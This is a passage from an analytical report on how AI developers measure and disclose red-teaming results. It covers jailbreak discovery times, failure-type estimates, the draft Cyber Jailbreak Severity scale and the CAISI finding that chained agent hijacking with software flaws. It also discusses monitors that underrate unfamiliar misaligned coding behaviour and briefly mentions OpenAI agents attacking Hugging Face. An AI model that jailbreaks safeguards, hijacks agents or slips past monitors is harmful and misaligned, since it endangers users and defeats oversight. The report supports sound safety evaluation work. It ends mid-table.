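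By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake to rank GPT-5.5, at six hours, just below the system that took seven, because the difference is far too small and the six hours concern cyber requests. UK AISI has found that jailbreaks outside biological misuse are often much easier to find, so six hours might even be a good result for cyber safeguards.

The ten-minute and seven-hour figures also don't describe the whole industry. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and simple, widely available attacks still work on some recent ones. In data from its public competition with Gray Swan, a model's general ability was almost unrelated to its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 is a perfect relationship). The institute says the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much effort developers put into them. Readers therefore can't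 assume that a newer or more capable model would take longer to break.

Developers can also choose how to summarise discovery times. Cunningham and colleagues report that the only high-risk jailbreak found in the production version took 30 hours, the longest minimum among their four systems. But the mean for the two-stage version was 33 hours, so the production version did slightly worse by that measure. The minimum depends heavily on how many jailbreaks testers find. If each takes a random time averaging 30 hours, the quickest of five will take about six hours on average, so a system with only one finding has an advantage on this measure. Cunningham and colleagues use the rate per query as their main measure because the others depend more on the volume of testing.

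### Failures per hour

Dividing failures by hours is another way to relate effort to results. While developing Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, Meta counted violating prompts (those that got the model to break its rules) per person per hour. If the rate falls between rounds of testing, the natural conclusion is that the model has become safer.

But the rate also depends on the testers. In the invented example below, the model never changes. Experts start at two failures found per hour and novices at one every two hours. The novices then double their rate as they learn. In the last round, everyone is tired and finds failures at half their most recent rate.

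| Round | Expert hours | Novice hours | Failures | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced team | 200 | 200 | 500 | 1.25 |
| Mostly novices | 40 | 360 | 260 | 0.65 |
| Same team after learning | 40 | 360 | 440 | 1.10 |
| Same team when tired | 40 | 360 | 220 | 0.55 |

A developer that published only the first and last rates could report that failures had fallen by more than half, while publishing only the second and third would make its model seem to have gotten worse. The rate can also fall because testers run out of ideas. If only new failure types count, the rate will tend to fall as testers use up the easy ones, whether or not anyone repairs the model.

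A developer can avoid these problems by having the same testers compare the old and new models blind, as OpenAI did with o3 and gpt-5-thinking. Learning and fatigue then affect both models about equally. A rate from last year's testers is a poor substitute, even if both teams were the same size and worked the same hours.

The definition of a failure matters as much as the hours. For GPT-5, testers spent 8 hours per report but 127 per dangerous answer. Rates per query also depend on how testers work, because those who switch from typing to scripts may send many more queries for each jailbreak they find. The system would then appear safer on Anthropic's main measure even if testers found jailbreaks as quickly as before.

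### Effort figures and security theatre

Despite these problems, developers should publish their hours. Readers can learn almost nothing from a report of no findings if they don't know how hard anyone looked. The four private organisations that found no qualifying jailbreak in Astra may have spent an afternoon on it or a month. Publishing the hours wouldn't show how deep the testing was, but if testers spent only an afternoon, readers would know the search wasn't thorough.

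Hours are also some evidence that a developer takes testing seriously. Any developer can call its testing extensive, but paying people with PhDs in biology for 380 hours of work takes money and time shortly before a release. A developer that wanted only good publicity could probably get it for less money.

This argument is weaker for bounties, where testers do much of the work unpaid. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first programme, about $20 per estimated hour. Apart from $50 for answering a survey, testers earned money only for successful answers. A large total of hours from a bounty may therefore reflect volunteers' enthusiasm more than the developer's commitment.

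Critics doubt that red-teaming deserves the trust developers and regulators place in it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature and found no clear agreement on what red-teaming means or what role it should play in regulation. They accept that it can be valuable but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safe without protecting them. They propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

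Effort figures can make this problem worse, because a large number sounds reassuring whatever the testers did. Anthropic's thousands of hours concerned a narrow group of weapons questions, and the UK AI Security Institute's results show that a system can be strong in one area and weak in another. Readers who see only a total for the whole model may assume the hours covered every risk. Feffer and Sinha's objection is convincing against that use of the figures, but much weaker when the developer ties the total to a particular danger, system and standard of success.

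Later critics, including Majumdar and colleagues and, in a 2026 review, Feffer, Qian and colleagues, have made the objection more specific. Majumdar and colleagues' standard is whether developers repair what testers find. By that standard, Anthropic's classifier tests were more than theatre, because they exposed weaknesses in the earlier design and Anthropic built the exchange classifier to address them. In the first programme, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a fault in how Anthropic had deployed the system. A test of the classifiers alone would have missed that fault.

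Sharma and colleagues don't count that report as a universal jailbreak, because the classifiers had worked. This is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed. A system card that applied the same rule could truthfully report thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, even if a tester had found a way past the product's safeguards.

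## Can a reader tell whether the testing found new kinds of failure?

Readers usually can't tell, because system cards rarely count failure types and testers can spend thousands of hours finding the same weakness repeatedly. The GPT-5 card is an exception, since OpenAI states that the 277 jailbreak reports from Gray Swan's arena fell into six groups. But to judge how much the testers had left to find, readers would also need the size of each group and the rule for sorting the reports.

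### New to whom?

A failure type is new to the campaign if no tester has reported it earlier in that campaign. It is new to the developer if it matches nothing in the developer's records of past tests and incidents. It is new to the field if nobody has described it publicly.

In the invented campaign on a medicine chatbot, seven testers reported the same weakness in advice about doses. Only the first report was new to the campaign. If last year's version had the same weakness, none of the seven was new to the developer. If a researcher had already published it, the developer could have learned about it without hiring anyone.

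The number of failure types new to the campaign shows how varied its findings were, while the number new to the developer shows what the developer learned, which is probably the best reason to pay outside testers. Failures new to the field matter to other companies, whose models may share the weakness. Outsiders can check only whether a failure is new to the field, and only in part, because developers and attackers keep many jailbreaks private.

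### One weakness, a thousand reports

A tester who finds a wording that makes the model fail can apply it to a thousand topics and submit a thousand reports. Anthropic's crowdworkers did something similar when they reused a template and changed a word or two. Every report might be valid, but a single fix might prevent all of the failures they describe.

The number of failure types depends on how the reports are grouped. Suppose testers use two methods of attack on the medicine chatbot, and each method works once for each of five drugs. The ten reports count as two types of failure if grouped by method, five if grouped by drug, and ten if grouped by both.

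| Reports belong together if they share | Failure types | Types seen only once |
|---|---|---|
| The method | 2 | 0 |
| The drug | 5 | 0 |
| Both the method and the drug | 10 | 10 |

Under the first two rules, the testers seem to be repeating themselves. Under the third, every report is a discovery.

Real data can behave the same way. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which does not concern red-teaming, groups items of text by the share of words they have in common. With a strict rule, nearly every item formed its own group, and the number of possible groups seemed unlimited. With a looser rule, the same data gave finite estimates, such as about 191 groups for one task and 550 for another.

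People also disagree about whether two examples are of the same kind. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a paper that applies methods from ecology to software testing, cites a study in which experts judged whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee and were right only 60% of the time. There is no agreed list of jailbreak types, so reviewers may well do worse at classifying jailbreaks.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes several possible rules for deciding whether a failure is new. A developer can use a fixed list of categories, measure how similar two failures are, or ask whether the fixes already in place would stop the new failure. The last rule seems the most useful for a system card, because the count roughly matches the number of separate fixes. It also takes the most work, because someone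 has to find out which failures each fix stops.

Some findings won't fit any group. OpenAI sorted the misaligned behaviour that its monitor flagged in GPT-5.5's replayed coding work into subcategories, and those left after human review covered 86.4% of the flags. A reader would naturally look for new types of failure in the other 13.6%, but OpenAI doesn't describe them.

### The chance that the next report is new

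Once a developer has grouped its reports, it can estimate how likely the next one is to show an unseen type. If *n* is the number of reports and *f*₁ the number of types seen exactly once, the chance is about

*f*₁/*n*

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. To see why it works, suppose one of the *n* reports is chosen at random and set aside. Its type is missing from the remaining reports only if that type occurred exactly once, which has a probability of *f*₁/*n*. If all the reports come from the same process, the next report should be about as likely to be of a new type as the one set aside.

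A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of types. If *S* is the number of types found, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice, the estimate is roughly *S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), or *S* + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2 if *f*₂ is zero. It is best read as a lower bound, because a sample may miss very rare types entirely.

The table applies both formulas to two invented ways of dividing Gray Swan's 277 reports into six groups.

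| Group sizes | Types seen once | Chance that the next report is new | Estimated total types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 80, 50, 20, 6, 1 | 1 | 0.4% | 6 |
| 150, 100, 24, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.1% | 9 |

In the first case the testers may have found every type, while in the second they have probably missed at least a third of the types. A card that reports 277 jailbreaks in six groups could describe either case.

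According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each type. If these were ten separate reports, no type occurred only once, and the Good–Turing estimate is zero.

A zero here doesn't rule out undiscovered types. A type that accounted for 1% of successful jailbreaks would have about a 6% chance of never appearing in 277 reports. The grouping alone could also have produced the zero. If the reviewers wanted a few broad groups, they would have put each unusual report into the nearest one, leaving no type with a single report.

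The chance of finding a new type of failure also differs between the next report and the next attempt. In the second invented case, three types were seen once, so the estimated chance is 1.1% for the next report (3 of 277 reports) and 0.01% for the next attempt (3 of the 28,367 attempts behind those reports).

### How well such estimates work in software testing

Böhme tried these methods on fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of partly random inputs to make it crash. In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library for a week and found no crashes, so Böhme counted the different paths that inputs took through the code.

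| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |

This approach gives some information even when testing finds no failures. In fuzzing, an input that causes a new crash must do something no earlier input did. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of seeing anything new is therefore an upper limit on the chance of an error. A red team that found no jailbreaks could in principle set a similar limit using types of model behaviour.

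The estimates were useful but sometimes far off. At 12 hours, the formula implied a total of about 6,370 paths. After a week the estimate was 5,408, so AFL had probably found about 91% of the paths by 12 hours, not the 78% implied by the earlier estimate. Earlier in the same run, the estimate was too low. Shortly before six hours, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000, but then AFL suddenly found many more.

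The surge happened because AFL keeps any input that takes a new path and tries variations on it, which makes neighbouring paths easier to reach. Böhme found that this bias faded in long runs. However, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a study showing that existing methods significantly underestimated the risk of undiscovered bugs for fuzzers of this kind.

Li and colleagues applied the idea to about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. An AI judge described the failures, and software sorted the descriptions into 538 categories. The researchers then drew sessions at random from the collection so that they could compare their estimates with the true values. At the start, about 15% of sessions would have shown an unseen type of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this share had fallen below 10%.

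Their method also lets a developer check the result after every session and stop as soon as it is good enough. Standard Good–Turing bounds hold only for a sample size chosen in advance, so a developer that keeps checking one and stops at a favourable moment will be too confident. Release decisions tend to involve this kind of repeated checking.

### Why red-teamers break the assumptions

The coding sessions came from ordinary use, whereas red-teamers choose their attacks. Li and colleagues can correct for a developer that deliberately tests some tasks more often, but only if the developer knows how much more often those tasks occur in testing than in real use, and nobody knows that ratio when an attacker improvises.

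Red-teaming practices can distort the Good–Turing estimate in either direction. Testers who find a working trick tend to submit variations of it, which adds reports without adding types and makes the search look nearly complete. A rule against duplicates has the opposite effect, because if a bounty pays only for the first report of each weakness and testers submit nothing else, every type occurs once and the estimate is always 100%. For a similar reason, Böhme excludes from his method testing tools that try something new every time.

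Discoveries can also come in bursts, as they did with AFL. A red team may find nothing new for a week until someone discovers a method that reveals several new types of failure. The estimate would be at its lowest just before that discovery.

### Two teams and their overlap

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists mark and release a sample, then see how many marked fish turn up in another sample. Red teams can do the same with failure types. Suppose one team finds 12 types and another finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found a third of the first team's types. If it also found a third of all the types that exist, the total is three times 10, or 30:

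12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together the teams have found 18 types, so coverage would be 60%.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. One more shared type would lower it to 24, and one fewer would raise it to 40. It also assumes that the teams work independently. If they exchange notes and end up with 8 types in common, the estimate drops to 15, and they appear to have found all but one. The biologists who tested GPT-5 through the API shared a Slack channel, so splitting them into two teams afterwards would have made coverage look far too high.

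Unequal difficulty has a similar effect. A system might have 40 failure types, 10 easy to find and 30 hard. If each team has an 80% chance of finding any easy type and a 5% chance of finding any hard one, each finds 9.5 types on average and they share about 6.5, which gives an estimate of around 14. The estimate is far below 40 because the types both teams find are almost all easy ones.

Teams with different skills or instructions can push the estimate too high instead. Biologists and hackers may find none of the same failures, and then the formula divides by zero. The comparison works best when teams have the same task, test the same version of the system and have no contact with each other. Several outside groups tested GPT-5's biological safeguards, so OpenAI could have reported how much their findings overlapped. But it strengthened the safeguards between some of the tests, so a lack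 of overlap might only have meant that it had fixed the earlier weaknesses.

### New types per hour

A discovery curve needs fewer assumptions. It shows how many failure types testers had found after each stretch of work. The two invented campaigns below both end with 12 types after 600 hours.

| Hours of testing | Types found, campaign A | Types found, campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 9 | 3 |
| 300 | 11 | 6 |
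| 450 | 12 | 9 |
| 600 | 12 | 12 |

Campaign B was still finding three new types every 150 hours when it stopped, so more testing would very probably have found more. Campaign A's curve had levelled off, which could mean that few types remained or that the testers were tired or out of ideas. A rising curve is therefore fairly strong evidence that a search was incomplete, but a flat one is only weak evidence that it was complete. Marking where new testers joined or the model changed would help readers interpret either curve.

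The whole curve is a much better guide than the time since the latest discovery, which AFL normally displays. That time was misleading in Böhme's example. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, though the expected wait for one was about 1.5 minutes. At 24 hours, it had found a new path 31 seconds earlier, but the expected wait had grown to about 15 minutes.

### How instructions narrow the search

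No curve or estimate can account for failures that testers were never going to look for. Feffer and colleagues used AI models as attackers to test how much instructions affect the results. They took five real sets of instructions for human red-teamers, including ones from Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, for example, the broadest instructions named only that category, and the narrowest named a particular poison.

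This produced 45 versions of the instructions. The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and used them on five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model judged the answers.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or narrow description of the harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
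| With or without worked examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Results differed between kinds of harm, which the averages don't show. With the narrowest instructions, the success rate rose again only for psychological harm, from 16.0% to 22.7%. For the other two kinds, narrower instructions led to fewer successes. In the statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a change of target model. The main patterns also held when a more capable, unnamed model did the attacking.

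The results for examples and definitions are less certain. Each of the five original texts either had them or didn't, so other differences between the texts could explain the gap. Human testers might also respond differently from a language model.

The experiment measured success rates but did not count new types of failure, and that count could fall as success rates rise. Feffer and colleagues suggest that worked examples help because they give the attacker a pattern to imitate. Imitation seems a poor way to discover anything new, so the instructions with the highest success rate may not be the best for finding unfamiliar failures.

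Automated attackers can also get stuck on one method. If a program is rewarded only for successful attacks on a fixed model, training does little to encourage other methods once one works nearly every time. Training the attacker against defenders that keep improving, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, reduces this problem.

Other researchers have tried to build variety into the attacks. Feffer and colleagues' review covers Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 technique for generating diverse prompts, and quality-diversity red-teaming, a 2025 approach. But prompts can differ widely in wording and topic and still exploit the same weakness, so a measure of prompt variety can't replace a count of the failure types the prompts exposed.

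### Failures the grader doesn't expect

When an attack triggers a new kind of failure, a person or program still has to recognise it. OpenAI tested whether the monitor it used on GPT-5.5's replayed coding work could do this. Graders of red-teamers' reports could also miss new kinds of failure, though this monitor doesn't grade those reports.

The monitor's instructions describe known categories of misbehaviour. To simulate a kind of failure that nobody had anticipated, OpenAI took cases that people had labelled, removed all or nearly all the detail about each case's category from the instructions, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still gave 95% of severity 3 cases a rating of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3.

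The difference matters because OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. With its full instructions, the monitor rated 21 real cases of that severity at least 3 in 97.6% of its checks. It would therefore probably flag an unfamiliar failure of the same severity, but rate it too low for a person to look at it. OpenAI says it is developing further steps to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

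This result also weakens another finding in the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI reports that the replayed coding work revealed no novel severe misalignment, but its monitor would have underrated more than half of the cases that could have contradicted this. The true share could be higher, because people had already recognised the removed categories and some may have resembled the categories that remained, while an unfamiliar failure might resemble none of them.

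## What do the figures leave out about severity and repair?

A count of failure types treats a rude reply the same as usable help with a weapon. Volume figures don't cover how severe each finding was or whether the developer fixed it. For GPT-5, OpenAI did disclose that 3 of the 46 reports from its biology testers were of practical use for weapons, but developers have no agreed scale for such judgements.

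### How people grade severity

Graders often use rubrics to assess dangerous knowledge. In the biology campaigns on GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied some of the rubrics, and experts developed others to match OpenAI's categories of biological risk. The rubrics tested whether an answer crossed the threshold for high-severity help. If a system card reports only whether answers crossed that threshold, readers can't tell a jailbreak that barely crossed it from one that went far beyond it.

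A numbered scale keeps more of this information, but grades near a boundary are unreliable. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour nearly always gave clear severity 3 cases at least a 3, but it did so only 69% of the time on 63 cases that people had labelled borderline. Serious failures are rare enough that a few borderline cases can noticeably change the count.

Bug bounties grade findings partly through their payment rules. Anthropic's bounty programme seeks universal jailbreaks, so a technique that unlocks a single very dangerous answer would not be enough. Microsoft grades AI vulnerabilities by the type of flaw and the sensitivity of the data. For example, it rates stealing a confidential model as critical, and working out a sensitive property of the training data as moderate if the data is confidential and low if it is public.

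For almost two decades, vendors, security teams and regulators have had a common scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article, warns against relying on such scores alone. CVSS doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to attackers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on it. A scale for jailbreaks would have the same problem, since a jailbreak that works on a customer-service chatbot is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems.

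### Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic published a draft scale in July 2026 after a dispute over a single finding. Amazon researchers had got Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released on 9 June, to identify several software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was minor because several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the code.

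The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Graders score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many kinds of attack |
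| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it | Already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the level, except that a jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. Graders may raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough, no fix is available soon, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other open findings. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic's sample ratings include critical for a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and informational for an example of a common website attack copied from tutorials.

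Grades on this scale can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have helped attackers a lot, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A developer could therefore report fewer severe jailbreaks than last year partly because other companies' models had caught up, so readers need to know the grading date.

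Keeping a jailbreak secret also lowers its grade. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets no points for discoverability, and its score would rise if it leaked. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it means the grade in a system card partly measures how well the developer and its testers have kept the jailbreak secret.

Resilient Cyber questions whether people will trust a scale that developers maintain. The concern is reasonable, since the rule on capability gain supports Anthropic's side of the argument about Fable 5. But there is also a good reason for the rule, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little extra harm. It is harder to say who should decide what attackers could already do.

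The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since proposed a similar framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores four components from 0 to 3, and capability gain has the most influence on the final rating. The forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

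### Three headlines from the same findings

Even with an agreed scale, a developer has to decide how to summarise the grades. It could publish the number of findings, the highest grade or a weighted total. Anthropic intends each CJS level to be "several times" more serious than the one below but doesn't give a multiplier. The table shows totals for three invented systems under three multipliers, with a low-severity finding always worth one point.

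| System | Findings | Highest grade | Total if each level is 3 times worse | 5 times worse | 10 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 low | Low | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 6 high | High | 54 | 150 | 600 |
| C | 1 critical | Critical | 27 | 125 | 1,000 |

System A looks worst by number of findings and system C by highest grade. By weighted total, the worst is A with a multiplier of 3, B with 5 and C with 10. If B were the successor to A, its developer could announce 90% fewer jailbreaks, while a critic using a multiplier of 5 could reply that the total danger had more than doubled.

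Duplicate reports inflate both the number of findings and the weighted total. The highest severity grade can rise but not fall as testing continues, which penalises developers that test more. Publishing the number of distinct findings at each grade would be simpler and would let readers apply their own weights.

### Two harmless flaws in ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer to carry out tasks for users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities but at first considered them useless to attackers because of the product's other security measures. After further analysis, CAISI combined them with a weakness in the AI agent itself to create an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, the attack could have let someone control the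 computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

Before CAISI's further analysis, a report could truthfully have listed two vulnerabilities of no practical use. That analysis soon changed the assessment of their severity completely, although the flaws were the same. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the early, mistaken judgement to OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI attributes it to CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a statement from CAISI's parent agency, doesn't settle who made the judgement, because it gives no findings and refers readers to the companies' posts.

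Checking for combinations takes far more work than grading findings one by one. A campaign that finds 12 types of failure needs 12 grades, but those types form 66 pairs and 4,083 combinations of two or more. Most are probably harmless, and nobody would test them all. Finding the dangerous ones takes people who understand several parts of the system. CAISI's team had experts in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, and OpenAI credits that mix of skills for the attack. If a developer had given the software to one contractor and the model to another, each might have reported only minor problems.

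Anthropic's rule about combinations helps only if the grader knows about the other open findings. Outside testers usually see only their own findings, so the developer has to connect them with the others.

A count of successful attacks can also leave out a weakness in the overall design. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours of testing ChatGPT agent. But FAR.AI's most important observation may well have been that the product's safety depended heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure.

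OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report, presumably by repairing the software flaws, since nobody can fully prevent AI agents from being hijacked. In a post on its Atlas browser, OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge that it expects to work on for years. If OpenAI repaired only the software flaws, this attack would no longer work, but an attacker could still combine agent hijacking with another software flaw.

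### From a finding to a repair

After a fix, the developer should repeat the original attack and keep it as a regression test for later versions. OpenAI did something like this with the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found in its monitoring system, using them to measure improvements. UK AISI also found configuration faults in OpenAI's products that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. Repeating an attack on the model alone wouldn't show whether OpenAI had repaired these faults, so some retests have to use the whole product.

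One finding can lead to a small patch or a complete redesign, and a table of fixes would count either as one fix. CyberScoop reports, for example, that government testers found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 is unusual because the company quantified it. Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, a side effect that developers could easily omit when they report a repair.

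The 99% figure is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. By the rule of three, Anthropic would have needed about 300 independent attempts to support it, even if every one had failed. The variety of attempts matters too, because 300 copies of the original prompt would test the repair much less thoroughly than 300 variations on that prompt. If 1% of independent attempts still got through, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 69 tries, though other safeguards might well stop the attacker before then.

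Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says that CAISI also independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim this. CAISI could consider the safeguards strong without having measured how often they block one particular technique.

Some risk will remain after any repair. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof concerns whether a successful prompt exists, but for a developer deciding whether to release a model, it is usually more useful to know how long an attacker would take to find one.

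### "All verified high-severity jailbreaks were blocked"

The GPT-5.5 card gives the result of OpenAI's outside cyber campaigns in one sentence, reporting that "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns were blocked" in the "final launch configuration". It makes nearly the same claim about biology. Both claims may be true, but a reader would need to check almost every word in them.

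| Wording | What a reader would need to know |
|---|---|
| "All" | How many there were |
| "Verified" | Who checked the reports, and how many they rejected or didn't check |
| "High-severity" | Where the cut-off was, and what happened to the findings below it |
| "From these campaigns" | Whether other tests found jailbreaks |
| "Blocked" | How many times OpenAI retried each one, and what stopped it |
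| "Final launch configuration" | The exact version, and whether OpenAI has changed it since |

OpenAI doesn't give the number of jailbreaks in either case. It could write the same sentence whether the repairs blocked 2 out of 2 or 200 out of 200, but blocking 200 would be much better evidence that they work on a wide range of attacks. The existence of 200 jailbreaks would also suggest that the earlier version had been very weak.

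Checking reports before counting them is sensible, since testers make mistakes and graders can flag harmless answers, but it gives reviewers a lot of influence over the result. If testers submit 100 reports, and reviewers confirm 60 and grade 10 of those as high severity, the developer can block those 10 and use OpenAI's wording while the other 50 confirmed jailbreaks still work. OpenAI doesn't say whether its own staff, the testers or somebody else did the verification. An independent reviewer would make the claim more convincing, particularly if the developer also published how many reports the reviewer rejected.

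The sentence about blocked jailbreaks covers only those "from these campaigns", which excludes UK AISI's universal jailbreak, the most serious one in the card. OpenAI describes that jailbreak separately, and UK AISI couldn't verify its repair. A reader who saw only the sentence about blocked jailbreaks could easily assume that it was included.

The number of retries matters too. If a jailbreak still works 10% of the time after a fix, a single retest will miss it nine times out of ten. A tester needs 29 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 10%. Retesting ten jailbreaks this way would take only 290 attempts, which is few for a company that runs automated attacks by the thousand.

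OpenAI published the card on 23 April 2026 and updated it the next day with information about API safeguards. It doesn't specify in the card whether the "final launch configuration" was the one in ChatGPT, the one in the API or both. Safeguards can differ between the two, and a jailbreak that fails in one may still work in the other.

### What developers withhold, and why

Developers have good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, because others could use it, including against other companies' models that share the weakness. Software companies often wait until a flaw is fixed before publishing details, but Anthropic points out that software flaws are generally easier to patch than jailbreaks. If a jailbreak exploits something basic about how a model works, the wait could be very long. Developers also worry about trade secrets, especially when outside reviewers work inside the company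 and could later take what they learned to a rival.

In July and August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI gave the two researchers three weeks of deep access to its internal systems, and they found several vulnerabilities. The nonprofits produced a 61-page private report and a shorter public summary, but had not verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

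The reviewers accepted these terms for a pilot. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that they didn't intend the pilot to provide full public transparency. They expect future evaluations to be more open. The case for more openness is strong, because a private report mainly helps the company that receives it. Outsiders can't judge how serious the vulnerabilities were or whether the fixes worked, and the company has less reason to hurry if nobody else knows what remains to be done.

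A reviewer can withhold details and still disclose that it has done so. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from its public evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of it affected METR's conclusions. A similar statement opens METR's August 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces in part. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they know that someone outside OpenAI has seen the missing material and considered its effect on the conclusions.

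Keeping attack methods secret doesn't justify withholding everything else. In its account of the CAISI test, OpenAI gave the number of vulnerabilities, the possible harm, the success rate and the time to repair, without explaining how to carry out the attack. It could have published the same facts about the verified jailbreaks in GPT-5.5. The strongest reason for silence is that announcing jailbreaks that still work might encourage people to look for them. But attackers already have reason to expect such jailbreaks, because the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

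## What do laws and proposed standards ask developers to report?

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require the largest AI developers to report on their safety testing. None of these laws requires developers to publish testing hours, the number of testers, severity grades or failure types. The most detailed proposed standard covers benchmarks rather than red-teaming. Developers therefore choose which volume figures to publish and how far to break them down.

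### The laws

The EU's AI Act has explicitly required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing since 2 August 2025. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety and security chapter describes a report for the European Commission's AI Office. In that report, developers explain how they ran and scored their evaluations, include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe the access and other resources they gave evaluators. Those resources could include testing time, so the AI Office may well receive figures that never appear in a system card.

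The public gets much less. Developers that follow the code publish a summary if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could probably meet the requirement on outside evaluators by naming the firms, without giving their hours. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows the California law.

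| Rule | Reporting on tests | Outside evaluators | Public? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Methods, results, sample outputs, evaluators' resources | Normally required, with exceptions | Full report goes to the AI Office; a summary is public where necessary | 2 August 2025 |
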